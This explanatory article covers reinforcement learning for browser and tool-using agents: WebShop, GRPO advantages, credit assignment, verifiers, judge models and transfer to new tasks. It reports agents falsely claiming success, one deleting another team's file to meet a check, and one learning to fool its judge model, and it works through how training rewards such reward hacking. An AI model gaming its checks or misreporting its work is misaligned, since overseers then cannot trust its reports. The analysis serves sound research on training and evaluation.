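# Reinforcement learning from environment outcomes for tool-using and browser agents, and how well it transfers to new tasks

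## What is outcome-based training of an agent, and what counts as a new task?

Outcome-based training teaches a language model to carry out tasks in software. The model attempts a task, a check at the end establishes whether the attempt succeeded, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. AI companies use it to train models that browse websites, repair code, search for information and operate office software. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks. In early 2026, they described the environments in which models practise such tasks as central to how the leading labs train their models. Whether practice on one set of tasks also makes a model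 better at new ones depends a good deal on which tasks count as new.

### Buying a red mug

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides a simulated online store where a model could practise tasks like finding a red ceramic mug for less than 15 dollars. The store was built from 1.18 million products listed on Amazon and comes with 12,087 written shopping instructions. It has a search page, pages of results, a page for each item and pages with further details about the item. The model can only type a query on the search page and can only choose one of the displayed buttons on the other pages.

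The model first receives an observation, which consists of the user's request and the text of the search page. It replies with an action, such as a search for "red ceramic mug", and the store returns a page of results as the next observation. The model opens a listing, selects red from the four colours available, checks the price and presses Buy, which ends the attempt. A language model that works in such a loop, choosing actions and reading their results until the task ends, is an agent. The store, including its rules for what each action does, is the environment. A trajectory is the full record of the actions and observations in one attempt.

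A language model produces only text, so an agent also needs code, called the harness, to show the model the page, turn its reply into a click and decide how much of the earlier record it sees. Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, which matters when one of them changes.

Then comes the final check. Each WebShop product carries attributes that the agent cannot see, and when the agent buys something, a program compares the product with the request:

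reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The mug request contains one attribute (ceramic), one option (red) and a price limit, so the denominator is three. A red ceramic mug at 12 dollars earns the full reward of 1, and the same mug in blue earns two thirds. The type match lowers the score of a product that fits the description but is clearly a different kind of product, such as a red ceramic plate. Any mug that meets the request earns the full reward, even if it isn't the one the instruction's writer had in mind.

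The agent receives this score once, at the end, so it is an outcome reward. Unlike WebShop, many environments give only 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Both kinds of score depend on what happened in the environment, which can differ from what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The program that determines the score is called a verifier. When no program can do this, a second language model, called the judge model, sometimes scores the outcome instead.

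### Copying attempts and learning from them

An older way to train the mug agent is to record people, or a stronger model, buying things and train the agent to do the same. This is called supervised fine-tuning. Given recorded situations sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the demonstrator took in each, training minimises −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), where π(a | s) is the probability that the model assigns to action a in situation s. This raises the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrator's actions. Every recorded step provides a training signal, and training needs neither a reward nor a working store.

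Reinforcement learning instead has the model generate its own trajectories, gives each trajectory τ a reward R(τ), and trains the model to increase the average reward, E[R(τ)]. No one specifies which query to type or when to go back a page, and a route that no person demonstrated earns full reward if it ends with the right mug. One popular method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Labs had already used reinforcement learning on chat assistants, but in a simpler form, with one prompt, one reply and one score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a chat reply as a decision problem with a single step, whereas an agent takes many steps, sees only part of the state of its environment, and changes what it will see next with each action.

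Labs had two reasons to want the second method. One was that demonstrations take a lot of human work to collect. For *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind gathered more than 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people on 104 small browser exercises, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. This took about 6,300 hours, or some 60 hours per exercise, even though the exercises used only toy pages.

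The other was coverage. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns to book flights from recordings of successful bookings. It never finds out what the site does after someone enters an invalid date. Once it makes a mistake, it is in a situation that the recordings do not contain, where another mistake is more likely. Even if one mistake did not make the next more likely, an agent that goes wrong on one step in twenty and cannot recover would finish a ten-step task only about 60% of the time. An agent that learns from its own attempts does see the error message when it enters an invalid date, and the reward favours the attempts in which it recovered.

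However, reinforcement learning mostly shifts the expense to building the environment and the check. The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a single training task at 200 to 2,000 dollars. Copies of websites cost around 20,000 dollars each, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack could cost 300,000 dollars. Real websites, unlike copies, rarely show whether the agent got everything right. For example, a form may appear to have gone through even though one of its fields holds the wrong entry. These difficulties are real, though Zhang, Chen and colleagues stress them to argue for a middle way, in which the agent learns from the consequences of its own actions without any reward.

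Reinforcement learning also has trouble getting started if the agent never succeeds, because no reward then separates good attempts from bad ones. When Yao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning in WebShop to a language model that had seen no demonstrations, the result was worse than a fixed rule that pasted the request into the search box and bought the first item. Developers therefore often begin with a warm start, a round of supervised fine-tuning that gets the agent to succeed occasionally, and then apply reinforcement learning. The DeepMind team trained on demonstrations and rewards at the same time and found that either alone did much worse. A reported gain "from RL" may therefore include the effect of demonstrations. Comparing the final model with the same model just after its warm start isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

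### A short history

The idea is older than capable language models. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *World of Bits*, used imitation and reinforcement learning to train agents to complete web tasks with raw keyboard and mouse actions. They had only 17 hours of human recordings, and Humphreys and colleagues later reported that imitation alone solved just 5% more tasks than random behaviour. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, explained that such work tended to stall because one mistake can ruin a whole sequence of actions, so the agent rarely succeeds and has little to learn from. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser and about 6,000 demonstrations. Their reward came from a model of human preferences, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.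 Reinforcement learning helped modestly, with people preferring its answers to the imitation-only model's 58% of the time. Simply generating 64 answers and keeping the one that the preference model ranked highest won 68% of the time. In 2022, WebShop used a program instead of human preferences to compute the reward, and the gain was again small. Reinforcement learning after imitation raised the average score from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100 but left full success at about 29%, half the rate of expert humans. It also cut the agent's average attempt from 9.4 steps to 4.8, and the agent chose the right colour or size less often.

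Progress came from better starting models and rewards that a program could check. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 learned from mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers, and R1, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, followed in early 2025. During 2025, developers applied the same method to agents. OpenAI announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach its o3 and o4-mini models how and when to use tools, and it released ChatGPT agent later that year. The agent's developers codenamed its computer-use part "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. They said that during training the model receives a set of tools and a grade for the result, but no instructions about which tool to use when. They stressed that the model must be able to complete tasks at a basic level before this training starts. One of them guessed that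 the training used roughly 100,000 times the computing power of the 2017 work. Barber and Denain found that by early 2026 coding remained a major source of demand for training tasks, while office work such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records had become a major area of growth. These office tasks were often set in imitations of commercial software.

### Six kinds of new task

An agent trained in one store will presumably get better at shopping in that store. Transfer is a change in performance, for better or worse, on something that training did not include. An improvement is more impressive the more the test differs from the training. The ladder below sorts possible tests by that difference, for an agent that has learned to buy single items in one store by typing queries and choosing buttons.

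| Rung | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A task of a familiar kind | Buy a green cotton cushion for less than 25 dollars |
| 2 | A harder task in the same environment | Find the cheapest red mug that meets five requirements, which means opening and comparing many listings |
| 3 | A website or code repository behind the same interface | Buy the mug in another store, with its own products and search engine, still by typing queries and choosing buttons |
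| 4 | The tools or the harness | Buy the mug in the original store through structured commands, or in a harness that cuts earlier pages from the record |
| 5 | The domain | Book a train ticket, or fix a bug in a program |
| 6 | The constraints on a familiar task | Buy the mug in the original store, but only from an approved seller and after asking the user to confirm the price |

Researchers use "generalisation" for all six. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They count a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as generalisation within a domain, and reserve "cross-domain" for tasks with substantially different tools, states or goals. They note that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalises concerns moves within a domain. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of over 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites,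 has separate tests for new tasks, new websites and new domains, and would class the move from Amazon to eBay as "cross-website". *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, sorts tests of tool use by whether the tasks, the tools or the environments are new. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the user's query, the available actions, what the agent observes and the domain. It found that such changes reduced the performance of both agents trained by imitation and agents trained by reinforcement.

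According to *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), most work on reinforcement learning for agents still tests mainly on tasks and interfaces similar to those in training. This is the least demanding test of transfer to new tasks. Yao and colleagues, for example, drew their 500 test instructions at random from the same pool as the 10,587 training instructions, so their main result covers only new requests of a familiar kind.

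Yao and colleagues did test at rung 3. They ran their agents on the real Amazon and eBay with 100 of the test instructions and no further training, using a little extra code to convert each page into the simulator's format. The agent trained with reinforcement learning scored 65.9 on Amazon and 62.3 on eBay, about the same as in the simulator. However, the agent trained only to imitate people completed 27% of the purchases on Amazon, compared with 25% for the reinforcement learning agent, and both completed 21% on eBay. The skill carried over to the real sites, but reinforcement learning had not improved the rate of full success in the first place.

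Training can transfer less well to a new harness than to a new website. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one harness. Its success rate there rose by 13.5 percentage points, from 32.5% to 46.0%, but it rose by only 3.3 and 4.6 points in two harnesses not used in training. The relative gains were closer, at 42% in the training harness and 29% and 38% in the other two, because the untrained model started at only 11% to 12% in those two. Still, most of the absolute gain did not transfer. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, offers an explanation. A model trained in a single fixed harness often learns to solve the task under that harness's conventions, such as its tool-call format, and its skill then depends on those conventions.

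Training an agent in one domain can make it worse in another. Liu, Guan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one environment at a time and tested it in others, including WebShop, a box-pushing puzzle and a simulated household. In their preliminary experiments, success rose in the training environment but fell in the unfamiliar ones. Testing the WebShop-trained model only on new shopping requests would have correctly shown an improvement at rung 1 but missed the decline in other environments.

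The numbering reflects what changes, and later kinds of new task are not necessarily harder. Deng and colleagues trained their models by imitation, and the largest one they fine-tuned got 52.0% of individual steps right on new tasks, 38.9% on new websites in familiar domains and 39.6% in new domains. Accuracy fell on unfamiliar websites but was no lower when the domain was also unfamiliar. New constraints come last, although the store, the tools and the mug may all be the same as before. They differ from the other kinds because they can make practised behaviour wrong. For example, if the final check in training covered only the purchase, the agent earned full reward every time it pressed Buy without asking, which is a mistake when the user wants it to ask first.

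## How does one success-or-failure score change a long chain of actions?

An attempt to buy the red mug may take ten actions and several hundred words, but the verifier returns a single number at the end. Training uses that number to change the probability of everything the agent wrote. GRPO does this by making the text of better attempts at a task more likely and that of worse attempts less likely. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, notes that the reports on models such as o1 and R1 leave out key details of their training. Public knowledge of the algorithm therefore comes largely from open research, mostly on much smaller models.

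### From a score to an update

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters θ determine the probability of each possible next token. Training looks for the parameters that give the highest average reward, J(θ) = E[R(τ)]. But the reward comes from a store and a verifier, and we cannot differentiate a web page with respect to the model's parameters.

The policy gradient gets around this. The probability of a trajectory is a product: the probability of the agent's first action, times the probability of the store's response, times the probability of the agent's second action, and so on. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The store's terms in that sum do not depend on θ, so they vanish on differentiation, which leaves

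∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the record of the attempt up to step t, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make action aₜ more likely. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same term for a demonstrator's actions. The policy gradient uses it for the model's own actions and weights each term by the reward for the whole attempt.

The derivation also shows which text to train on. A trajectory mixes text that the agent wrote with pages that the store returned, and the training program handles both as one string of tokens. Since the store's terms have dropped out, developers apply a mask that sets the contribution of every environment token to zero. Without the mask, according to *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025), a search agent would learn to generate retrieved documents instead of learning when and how to search. *Search-R1* (2025)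 reports more stable training and better results with the mask for models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. But the benefit can be modest. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 36.1 points across seven question-answering tests with the mask and 34.5 without it, and its scores on two of the tests were the same either way.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula makes every successful attempt more likely, while failed attempts contribute nothing. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but varies a great deal when it comes from only a handful of attempts. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* notes that this variation makes training unstable. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, the expected reward, from the actual reward and weight each action by the difference, called the advantage. As long as the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting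 it leaves the average gradient unchanged and can greatly reduce the variation.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, gets the baseline from a second model that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which instead uses the average reward of other attempts at the same task. The paper argues that the second model adds a lot of memory and computation, because it is typically about as large as the first, and that its predictions are hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

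### Eight attempts at one mug

GRPO begins by running the agent several times on the same task from the same starting state. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers to each mathematics question. Agents need more time per attempt, and researchers commonly run five to eight. Each attempt i receives a reward Rᵢ, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts to buy the mug and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25. When k of G attempts succeed, the standard deviation of these rewards is √(k(G − k)) ÷ G (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). Here that is √12 ÷ 8, or 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Every token the agent wrote in a successful attempt, from the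 first search query to the final click, gets the same +1.73.

| Successes in eight attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard task counts for more than a routine success on an easy one, and a rare failure on an easy task draws a heavy penalty.

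*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO, which uses a group average, with PPO, which uses a trained predictor, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 72.8% success and PPO 54.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80.4% against 77.6%, so GRPO's main advantage at that size is that it needs less computation.

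### Limiting each update

Running an agent through a website is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch of attempts. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the model that produced the batch. GRPO corrects for this with the importance ratio, ρ, which is the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The quantity to maximise for each token is

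min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is usually 0.2. Suppose the agent typed "red" with probability 0.30 in a successful attempt. Raising that probability improves the objective only up to 0.36. In a failed attempt, lowering it improves the objective only down to 0.24. The minimum ensures that clipping never blocks a correction. If other updates have made a good token less likely, training can still raise its probability. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect.

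Clipping can reduce exploration. In *DAPO*'s example, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 is unrestricted because its limit, 1.08, is above the maximum probability of 1. Likely tokens can therefore become nearly certain while unlikely ones barely grow. In early experiments, the attempts within some groups became almost identical, which is a serious problem for a method that learns from differences within a group. *DAPO* raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 but kept the lower limit at 0.8, because reducing it would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens to zero.

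The original GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two models' token probabilities differ. Many developers now leave it out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the penalty came from training on human preferences, where the reward is a learned model that is reliable only for text similar to its training data. A program that checks answers doesn't have this weakness, and dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also dropped the penalty, but its browser agent's reward came from a judge model, which this argument does not cover.

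### Tasks that teach nothing

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The parameters then do not change, however sensible or foolish the agent's individual actions were.

Often, all the attempts in a group succeed or all of them fail. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the probability of this in a group of G attempts is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that is under 1% for a task the agent solves half the time, about 10% at a success rate of one in four, and 66% at one in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the measured success rates of an 8-billion-parameter model, and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no learning signal, as would 17% of groups of 64. The same formula applies to agent tasks, but the share depends on the task collection.

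Larger groups bring diminishing returns. Bay and Yearick calculate that when the agent succeeds half the time, a group of 11 attempts gives 95% of the update that an unlimited number would give. When the agent succeeds 5% of the time, reaching that level takes a group of 69. Choosing tasks that the agent solves only some of the time usually takes less compute than enlarging the group.

*DAPO* uses a version of this filter called dynamic sampling. The program keeps drawing tasks, discards any group whose attempts all succeeded or all failed, and updates the model only when the batch is full of mixed groups. Dynamic sampling was the last of a series of changes, and adding it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. For agents, the discarded attempts add substantially to the work of training. Yang and colleagues collect attempts until they have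 48 mixed groups of five, or 240 attempts, for each iteration. Their main run gathered about 54,000 attempts, while even 140 iterations would have used only 33,600. On live websites, however, the filter also helps by discarding groups in which every attempt failed because a site was down or blocked the browser.

A task's difficulty depends on the current model. A task with no successes in eight attempts today may yield two next week, and a task that was once useful eventually yields eight out of eight, so filtering tasks once before training isn't enough. Repeated filtering acts as a kind of automatic curriculum because it selects harder tasks as the agent improves. Partial credit, like WebShop's two thirds for a blue mug, can also provide a signal when no attempt in a group fully succeeds, because some failures then score higher than others.

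How much weight the remaining tasks should get is less settled. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a group's update in GRPO is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so groups split evenly between success and failure still change the model most. Without the division by the standard deviation, the size would be proportional to the square of the standard deviation. In the mug example, a group with one success in eight has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group with the division, and 44% without it. Liu, Chen and colleagues regard the extra weight on very hard and very easy tasks as a bias and remove the division. For agents, the effect seems small and depends on the environment. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Feng and colleagues' own method solved 75.2% of WebShop tasks without the division and 72.8% with it, but did equally well either way in ALFWorld.

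Even with the division, easy problems can dominate training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found larger gradients on easy problems than on hard ones. Training a 3-billion-parameter model only on hard problems was much slower, but given 128 tries, the model solved more of the problems the original model had failed to solve. These were not agent tasks, but the results suggest that a filter tuned for fast progress may not be the best for solving new tasks.

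### Getting the first success

An agent that never succeeds learns nothing at any group size, and one that rarely succeeds learns little. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, only 8% of groups of eight contain a success, compared with 57% if it succeeds on 10%. A supervised warm start of a few hundred demonstrations that raised the success rate from 1% to 10% would therefore make about seven times as many groups useful.

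Many of the skills a new agent lacks are simple. If it writes a click in the wrong format, it fails even with a good plan, and imitating demonstrations fixes this quickly. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) says the agent picks up basic web skills during this warm start, and calls it a crucial foundation for the reinforcement learning that follows. Yang and colleagues used only 412 demonstrations for their 4-billion-parameter browser agent. The agent also learned without them, but it improved much less on hard tasks.

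A warm start isn't always needed. Feng and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, already trained to follow instructions, solved about 4% of ALFWorld tasks when prompted. If all tasks were equally hard, 28% of groups of eight attempts would include at least one success. Training with GRPO raised the model's success rate to 72.8%.

### Good steps in failed attempts

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it penalises the good steps in a failed attempt along with the mistake that caused the failure. If the agent in the example above types an excellent query, opens the right listing and then buys the mug in the wrong colour, blue, the query and the colour choice both get −0.58. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment.

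Averaging over attempts corrects part of the error. If both successful attempts and two of the six failures began with the excellent query, its advantages add up to about +2.3, and training makes it more likely. But a group of eight is small enough for luck to matter. If one success and five failures began with the same query, the sum would be about −1.2, and training would make a good query less likely. If all eight attempts began with it, the sum would be zero.

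Longer tasks make this worse, since more actions share one score. An attempt in ALFWorld can run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens. Zhang, Geng and colleagues call credit assignment over long sequences of tool calls a critical and largely unsolved problem. One remedy is to have another model score each step, as *DeepSeekMath* did for mathematics, but training then depends on how accurate those scores are.

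Feng and colleagues found a way to compare individual steps without one. Their method, group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO), relies on the fact that attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. After the attempts have finished, the program collects every action that the agent took from that state and compares what followed. Each action gets the final reward, reduced by a fixed percentage for every step between the action and the end of the attempt. The action's step advantage is its discounted reward minus the average for that state, optionally divided by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds this to the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt:

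A(action) = A(attempt) + ω × A(step)

The GiGPO experiments set the weight ω to 1. In the WebShop example, one attempt opens the second item on a results page, finds it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. Another attempt clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. If the reward shrinks by 10% for each step left before the purchase, opening the first item is worth 0.9, opening the second item 0.73 and going to the next page 0. The average is 0.54, so the step advantages before any scaling are +0.36, +0.19 and −0.54. GRPO would have given both items in the successful attempt the same credit. GiGPO gives the right item more credit than the wrong one, but the wrong item still gets some because that attempt eventually succeeded.

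| Model parameters | Environment | Success with GRPO | Success with GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| 7 billion | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| 1.5 billion | WebShop | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| 7 billion | WebShop | 66.1% | 75.2% |

These figures are averages over three training runs, for the version without division by the standard deviation. The gains of 9 to 13 points are large for a change that added about half a second to training iterations of roughly six minutes. Removing either part of the advantage made the results clearly worse. However, the agents were tested in the same environments they trained in, so the results show how efficiently agents learn but not how well they perform in unfamiliar environments.

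GiGPO also needs states to recur exactly. In ALFWorld more than 65% did, partly because untrained agents get stuck in loops. A live web page with changing advertisements or prices may never look the same twice, and if no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Researchers still use GiGPO for comparison. *State2State* (2026), for example, used it to test whether an extra training stage before reinforcement learning still helped when the algorithm already gave credit to individual steps.

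### Long attempts

The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt before it averages over attempts. Every attempt then has the same total weight, so each token in a long attempt counts for less. In the mug example, the penalty per token is ten times smaller in a failed attempt of 5,000 tokens than in one of 500. Liu, Chen and colleagues show that this encourages short successes and long failures, and argue that it may explain part of the growth in response length that others had taken as a sign of better reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, lists responses that get longer without getting more accurate as a symptom.

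For agents, the problem also appears at the level of turns, where a turn is everything the agent writes between two observations. Some versions of GRPO divide an attempt's contribution by its number of turns. Each turn then gets a fifth of the credit for a successful purchase that took 5 turns, but only a twenty-fifth if the purchase took 25. The hardest tasks tend to need the most turns, so the division weakens the signal where successes are rare. Yang and colleagues leave out this division for that reason, though they still average over the tokens within each turn. Without it, long failures also weigh more, and a single rambling attempt can account for much of a group's update.

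Every training run also limits how many steps an attempt may take. If the limit is too low, some tasks become impossible and every attempt in their groups fails. A high limit is wasteful early in training, because a weak agent fills the extra steps with repeated clicks and dead ends, and the final score applies to all of them. One compromise is to start with a moderate limit and raise it once the agent is competent. Yang and colleagues raised the limit from 15 steps to 30, which worked better than any fixed limit they tried. They suggest that the shorter stage stabilises early exploration and the longer one teaches the agent to handle tasks that need more steps.

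Limiting the length of an attempt adds noise to the score, because an attempt that was going well gets the same score as a hopeless one if it reaches the limit. *DAPO* reports that ignoring cut-off answers, instead of penalising them, made training on mathematics much more stable and raised the competition score from 30 to 36. The case for ignoring them is less clear for agents, because finishing within a reasonable number of steps is often part of the task.

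### One training iteration

The pseudocode below uses Yang and colleagues' settings for their browser agent: 48 mixed groups of five attempts, clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.28, two passes over each batch, and no drift penalty.

```
old_model ← copy of model
batch ← empty

while batch holds fewer than 48 groups:
    task ← next training task
    run 5 attempts at task with old_model, each in a fresh environment
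    R ← final score of each attempt
    if the scores in R differ:               # skip uniform groups
        A ← (R − mean(R)) / std(R)           # one advantage per attempt
        add the attempts and A to batch

repeat 2 times, working through batch in small portions:
    for each attempt i in the portion:
        for each turn in attempt i:
            for each token the agent wrote:  # skip environment text
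                ratio ← P(token | model) / P(token | old_model)
                gain  ← min(ratio × A[i], clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.28) × A[i])
            turn_gain ← mean of gain over the turn's tokens
    adjust model to increase the sum of turn_gain over all turns
```

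## Who decides whether the task succeeded, and what if the check is wrong?

The training loop treats each attempt's final score as correct, so scoring errors lead to wrong updates. If all eight attempts at a task fail but the check wrongly accepts one, GRPO gives that failure an advantage of +2.65, when the group should have produced no learning signal. This error is a false positive. A false negative, where the check rejects a success, makes good behaviour less likely.

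False positives do the most damage on hard tasks. With a check that accepts every success and 10% of failures, 91% of accepted attempts are real successes if the agent solves the task half the time, but only 9% are if it solves the task 1% of the time.

### Four kinds of check

The strictest check compares the agent's answer with a known one. In *Search-R1*, for example, search agents answer questions with short recorded answers, and a program gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This check rejects a wrong answer however persuasive it is, but it may also reject a correct answer that is worded differently. If the recorded answer is "New York City", an agent that writes "New York" gets 0. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent found the answer, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a careful search.

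For code, the usual check is a set of tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes how the team builds coding tasks from changes developers have already made on GitHub. A program separates each change into the fix and its tests, then restores the code to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The agent sees a description of the problem and earns the reward if its own repair passes. Tests accept any repair that works, however the agent wrote it, but they cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. They can also be wrong. The Qwen Team found tests that expected a typo in the output, so an agent that spelled the word correctly would fail.

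When an agent books flights or edits customer records, a program can inspect the database afterwards, so a false report of success earns no reward. However, the program inspects only the parts of the state that its author listed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the safety firm Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A check that measured only the free space would have counted this as a success.

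Many tasks have no recorded answer, no tests and no database that the developer can open. Yang and colleagues trained their browser agent on live websites, where most tasks are like this, so they used a judge model to decide whether each attempt succeeded. The judge receives the task, the agent's final answer, a list of its actions with the browser's responses, and three recent screenshots. It then writes an explanation and a verdict. In one example, the agent had to find the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011. The agent searched around Quincy, Washington, and named a dentist 0.2 miles away whose address had a different zip code. The judge rejected the attempt because the search had stayed in Quincy. With only three screenshots, though, a judge can miss a mistake visible only on an earlier page.

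Programs still score the clear cases in this set-up. An attempt that runs out of steps or gives no final answer gets 0 without a call to the judge, and one that ends in repeated formatting errors gets −1.

### How accurate is a judge model?

A typical training run with GPT-4.1 as the judge made 43,200 calls to it, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents per verdict. To save this money, Yang and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter judge to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts on 12,500 attempts. At the same price per call, those verdicts would have cost about $158, so the new judge could pay for itself within one run, excluding the cost of training and running it.

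They tested the new judge on 500 other attempts, collected at different stages of training, and it agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of them. Its F1 score was 92.1%, treating GPT-4.1's verdicts as correct. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted attempts that were successes, with recall, the share of successes that the judge accepted. F1 can be misleadingly high when most attempts succeed. The two figures imply that GPT-4.1 accepted roughly 60% to 70% of the 500 attempts, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored about 75% to 82% on F1. The training results are better evidence. The agent trained with the small judge averaged 68.3% on three web benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for the one trained with GPT-4.1.

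Yang and colleagues also tried Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size without this training, as the judge. With it, the agent earned higher rewards during training but succeeded far less often in evaluation, because it had learned to get high scores from the judge instead of completing the tasks.

The small judge learned to copy GPT-4.1's mistakes along with its correct verdicts, so its agreement with GPT-4.1 doesn't show that it agrees with people. GPT-4.1 also scored the evaluation that revealed the problems with Qwen3-VL-8B, and the benchmark averages came from two other OpenAI models. AgentRewardBench, a harder test, contains 1,302 attempts with verdicts from human experts. On it, the 8-billion-parameter judge had a precision of 72.8%, so more than a quarter of the attempts it accepted were failures. GPT-4o, in a simpler set-up, had a precision of 68.1%.

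Yang and colleagues consider their result a lower bound, because the attempts came from agents with different actions and lacked most of the browser feedback that their judge normally receives. These differences probably explain part of the drop. They also mean that we can't infer much about a judge's accuracy on one agent and harness from its accuracy on another.

### When fooling the judge pays better

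Suppose a browser agent can work in two styles. When it works carefully, it completes 30% of its tasks, and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of its failures. When it rushes and confidently claims success, it completes only 10%, but the judge wrongly accepts 40% of its failures. If the judge accepts all real successes, the average rewards are:

- careful: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37
- confident: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46

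Training therefore favours the confident style. As that style becomes dominant, the average reward rises from 0.37 to 0.46 while real success falls from 30% to 10%. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. It can happen without a plan to deceive, because GRPO reinforces whatever scores above average.

A judge that makes more mistakes can do less harm if it makes them equally often for both styles. If it accepted 40% of failures in each, careful work would earn an average reward of 0.58 and confident claims 0.46, so training would favour careful work. The harm comes from errors that one style provokes more than the other. In the original example, the confident style earns more reward once the judge accepts more than 30% of its failures.

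Testing the judge before training may not reveal the problem. The judge in the example is right about 93% of careful attempts but only 64% of confident ones. A developer who tested it on a careful agent would be satisfied, and training would then produce more and more of the confident attempts that the judge often gets wrong. Testing on attempts from several stages of training helps, but only with tricks the agent has already found.

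### What agents have exploited

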